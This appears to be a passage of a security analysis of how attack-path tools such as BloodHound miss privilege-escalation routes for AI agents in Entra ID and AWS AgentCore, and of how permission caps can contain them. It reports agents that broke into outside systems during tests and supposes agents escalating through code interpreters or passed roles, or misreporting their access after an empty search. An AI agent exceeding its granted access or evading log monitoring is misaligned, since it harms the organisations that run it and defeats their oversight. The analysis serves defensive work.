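Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that anyone who can add a login credential to a blueprint can act as all of its agents, even those in other organisations' directories. In a second article, Datadog demonstrated the attack on a privileged agent through another company's blueprint. A company that collects data only from its own directory may see what such an agent can reach but not everyone who can control it.

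*Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes how BloodHound's paid edition connects each agent identity to the matching service principal, so a path can continue into the rest of Entra ID and Azure. The paid edition also covers agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. These agents can use someone else's credentials.

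Suppose an employee is allowed to use a Copilot Studio agent whose maker has access to sensitive Azure resources. If the agent logs in with its maker's credentials, the employee can reach those resources through the agent without having any Azure permissions. BloodHound represents this change of identity with the AZAgent_ActsAs edge. Some agents accept anonymous users, so the path can begin with someone who has no account.

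BloodHound draws this edge only after confirming that the agent does not use the employee's own credentials. The July 2026 version also leaves out several relationships that its collector could not yet read reliably, including connection sharing and some rights to run automated workflows. These omissions fit SpecterOps' policy of keeping doubtful edges out of the path search. Support for agents in Azure AI Foundry, another Microsoft platform for building them, was still under development. That version did not model Foundry agents or their identities, so a no-path result for one had almost no value.

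### Agents that query the graph

SpecterOps also announced BloodHound Hunter in July, an interface that lets approved AI agents query BloodHound's findings and graph. An agent could use it to rank repairs, or to judge what it or another agent can reach. Hunter's answers would have the same gaps as the edge catalog. If an agent finds no path from its own role to the payroll records and reports that it has no access to them, it has made the closed-world assumption for the administrator.

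The agent's final answer may omit details that an analyst would see in the tool. An interface for agents should therefore return the catalog version, the installed extensions and the collection date with every empty result, and the agent should include them in its answer. If the agent can read its own policies, it could also list the permissions that the catalog does not cover.

Access to the graph is a form of authority, because the graph shows which routes are open. Expert Insights' *Hackers Exploit AWS Identity Controls to Hijack AI Tools and GPU Resources* (2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig observed in November 2025, in which the attacker read findings from an AWS access-analysis tool to look for ways to escalate. An organisation that gives an agent access to BloodHound should treat that permission as sensitive.

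### Permissions that no rule has classified

To say more than that the tool found nothing, the administrator has to examine the permissions that the catalog does not cover. Let P(a) be the operations that the agent's role may perform, M those whose effects the catalog models, and H those that a reviewer has judged harmless. The unclassified operations are:

U(a) = P(a) − (M ∪ H)

The administrator treats everything in U(a) as dangerous until someone has reviewed it. Before a rule for AgentCore existed, the operation that creates code interpreters would have been in U(a), so the agent would have needed a review instead of getting a clean report.

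P(a) comes from the agent's policies and AWS's list of operations. If a policy uses a wildcard to allow every AgentCore operation, P(a) grows whenever AWS adds one, so the administrator has to recompute it even if nobody has edited the policy.

Reviewers also need a way to judge an unfamiliar operation. The security testing company Software Secured suggests asking whether it lets someone:

- run code,
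- create or change credentials,
- change permissions,
- make a more powerful service act for them,
- influence something that runs code, for example by changing its settings.

Creating a code interpreter clearly meets the first test, so a reviewer could have flagged it on the day AWS released the service.

However, the provider's own list can mislead reviewers. An older version of AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore* mentioned passing a role in its entry for creating an agent runtime, but not in its entries for creating a browser or a code interpreter. A later version mentions it for browsers too. A reviewer who searched the older list for operations that involve passing a role would have put browser creation and code interpreter creation, both dangerous, in H.

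M can also hide mistakes. An operation belongs in M only if the catalog covers all of its effects, and Shevrin and Margalit's treatment of stack updates showed how easily developers can encode one effect and miss another. Operations that are dangerous only in combination can end up in H if reviewers look at them one at a time.

Most of the resulting warnings will be false alarms. Suppose 30 agents share a role that allows 200 operations, and the catalog or earlier reviews cover 150 of them. If 2 of the remaining 50 allow escalation, 48 of the 50 warnings (96%) are false. Reviewing all 50 at 20 minutes each takes about 17 hours, and the results apply to all 30 agents. The results can also be used for other roles, although some operations need another review because their danger depends on which resources the role covers.

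Adding the 50 operations to the graph as edges to everything they might affect could make every agent appear to reach every target, and nobody could tell which agents to fix first. Security Risk Advisors' *Pruning Garden Paths in AWS with Neph* introduces an AWS tool designed to avoid "polluting the graph with noisy relationships". A separate list of unclassified operations keeps the graph usable and still shows the administrator what the graph leaves out.

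Tests can shorten the list. In *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow*, Art (2026) insists on testing what his AI-assisted search finds, because language models also suggest attacks that don't work. A successful test justifies a new rule, but a failed one is weaker evidence that an operation is harmless, because the attack might work under other conditions.

### Caps on what an agent can do

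An administrator can also cap permissions, so that some operations fail whatever the agent's own policies allow. AWS offers two main ways to do this. A permission boundary limits one user or role, while a service control policy (called an organisation policy below) limits all the users and roles in the accounts it covers. A role needs permission at every level:

Effective(a) = Granted(a) ∩ Boundary(a) ∩ OrganisationPolicy(a)

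How a cap is written determines whether it depends on the edge catalog. Software Secured tested 16 escalation scenarios, two of them involving Bedrock and AgentCore, in two AWS environments, one unrestricted and one with caps applied by a Sonrai Security product. All 16 worked in the unrestricted environment and none worked in the capped one. But Software Secured, which did the research in partnership with Sonrai, credits this to caps "aligned to known escalation primitives". The test shows that AWS enforces a correctly targeted denial, but not how the caps would perform against a technique that nobody had listed.

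Sonrai's example of a cap for AgentCore has this weakness. It blocks everyone except one approved role from using a particular code interpreter, but it doesn't protect a different AgentCore resource that runs with the same role as the interpreter. A broader policy could deny passing any role to AgentCore. That would cover all four resource types in Elastic's rule if creating each one requires permission to pass a role, but it would not stop an agent from using an interpreter that already exists.

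A cap that allows only reviewed operations does not need a list of escalation techniques, because it blocks new AWS operations by default. It relies instead on the reviewers' judgment about what it allows. It also has to apply in the right place:

| Cap | Depends on a list of techniques? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation policy that denies named operations | Yes | An unnamed operation has the same effect |
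| Permission boundary that allows the agent's role only reviewed operations | No | The agent gains control of another role, which the boundary does not limit |
| Organisation policy that allows only reviewed operations in the agent's account | No | An allowed operation has an effect the reviewers missed |

In the AgentCore example, a boundary on the agent's role would not restrict the code interpreter, because the interpreter runs with the passed role. To prevent the escalation, the boundary would have to stop the agent from creating the interpreter or passing the role. An organisation policy applies to both roles if they are in the same account. If that policy allows only certain operations in the account, the agent can't perform any others with a role there, however it gained the role.

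This limit holds even if the edge catalog is incomplete, but it restricts operations rather than data, so the agent may still reach the payroll records if C includes reading stored files. The agent might also move to a role in another account or find a password for an outside system. In addition, AWS does not apply organisation policies to the organisation's own management account.

An agent may also be able to remove a cap. cloud-audit lists four permissions that let a principal delete or replace a permission boundary. A cap has to block these too, and a cap that allows only reviewed operations will block them as long as the reviewers don't approve them.

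Caps can wrongly block legitimate work. Giving agents a separate AWS account reduces the damage, because a strict organisation policy on that account does not affect other teams. According to Sonrai, ordinary developers usually can't set such a policy and have to ask whoever manages the organisation. Sonrai therefore expects many teams to put off securing AgentCore.

Developers can limit some permissions by resource name. AWS's *Deployment roles*, part of a sample project for coding agents, restricts which policies a role's holder may create new versions of, though Software Secured claims that AWS offers no way to do this. The sample also limits which roles the holder may pass, and to which services. However, it lets the holder rewrite policies whose names start with the project's prefix, so a passed role could gain permissions after a reviewer has approved it, unless something else controls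 what that role may do.

### How much the gap matters

This work may seem excessive if intruders mostly use known techniques. Kohler writes that attack graphs have become more complex but attackers' "techniques remain the same". On this view, an organisation can remove most of its risk by closing every path in a good catalog, and should do that before worrying about undiscovered steps.

The intrusion that Sysdig observed supports him. Brucato and Clark (2026) report in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* that the attacker became an administrator in eight minutes. TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* describes strong signs that a language model helped with reconnaissance, code and decisions. But the attacker got in with credentials from a public storage area and escalated by changing the code of a Lambda function, a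 technique that is on Gietzen's 2018 list and that PMapper has a rule for. AI made the attack faster, but a tool with an old catalog could have shown the escalation step.

One intrusion isn't enough to establish what most attackers do. The argument also has a selection problem, because intruders have little reason to look for new techniques while the old ones still work. Evidence from organisations that left known paths open is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would do in one that had closed them.

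Art's search, which found a dozen or more new techniques, is the best evidence that AI can find unlisted steps. But Art designed the workflow and the tests, and his agents could fail in a lab without consequences. He does not report how many suggestions failed. An agent experimenting in a company's real account would probably make many failed requests, which could reveal it if someone was watching the right logs. AWS does not log the use of code interpreters by default, according to Sonrai, although it does log their creation.

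An agent may not need to discover anything difficult to use a path missing from the catalog. AWS documents how to give a code interpreter a role, so an agent could do this just to finish a task, without planning to escalate. Near-copies of known techniques, such as the previously undocumented one using stack sets, also take little insight to find. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems without authorisation during tests, so it is unsafe to assume that agents will keep to their assigned targets.

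Agents also get many more attempts than a typical intruder, so a risk that is negligible for one task can be serious for an agent that runs all day. For example, if an agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of using an unlisted escalation step during a task, the chance of it doing so at least once in 1,000 independent tasks would be about 63%. This rate is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real one.

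Both sides could therefore be right about different cases. Closing known paths probably prevents most of the intrusions companies now face, while unlisted steps matter more when a capable agent operates in a company that has already closed the known paths. To measure the difference, investigators would have to compare each step of an intrusion, or of an agent's unauthorised actions, with the catalogs available that day and count the steps that no tool could have shown.
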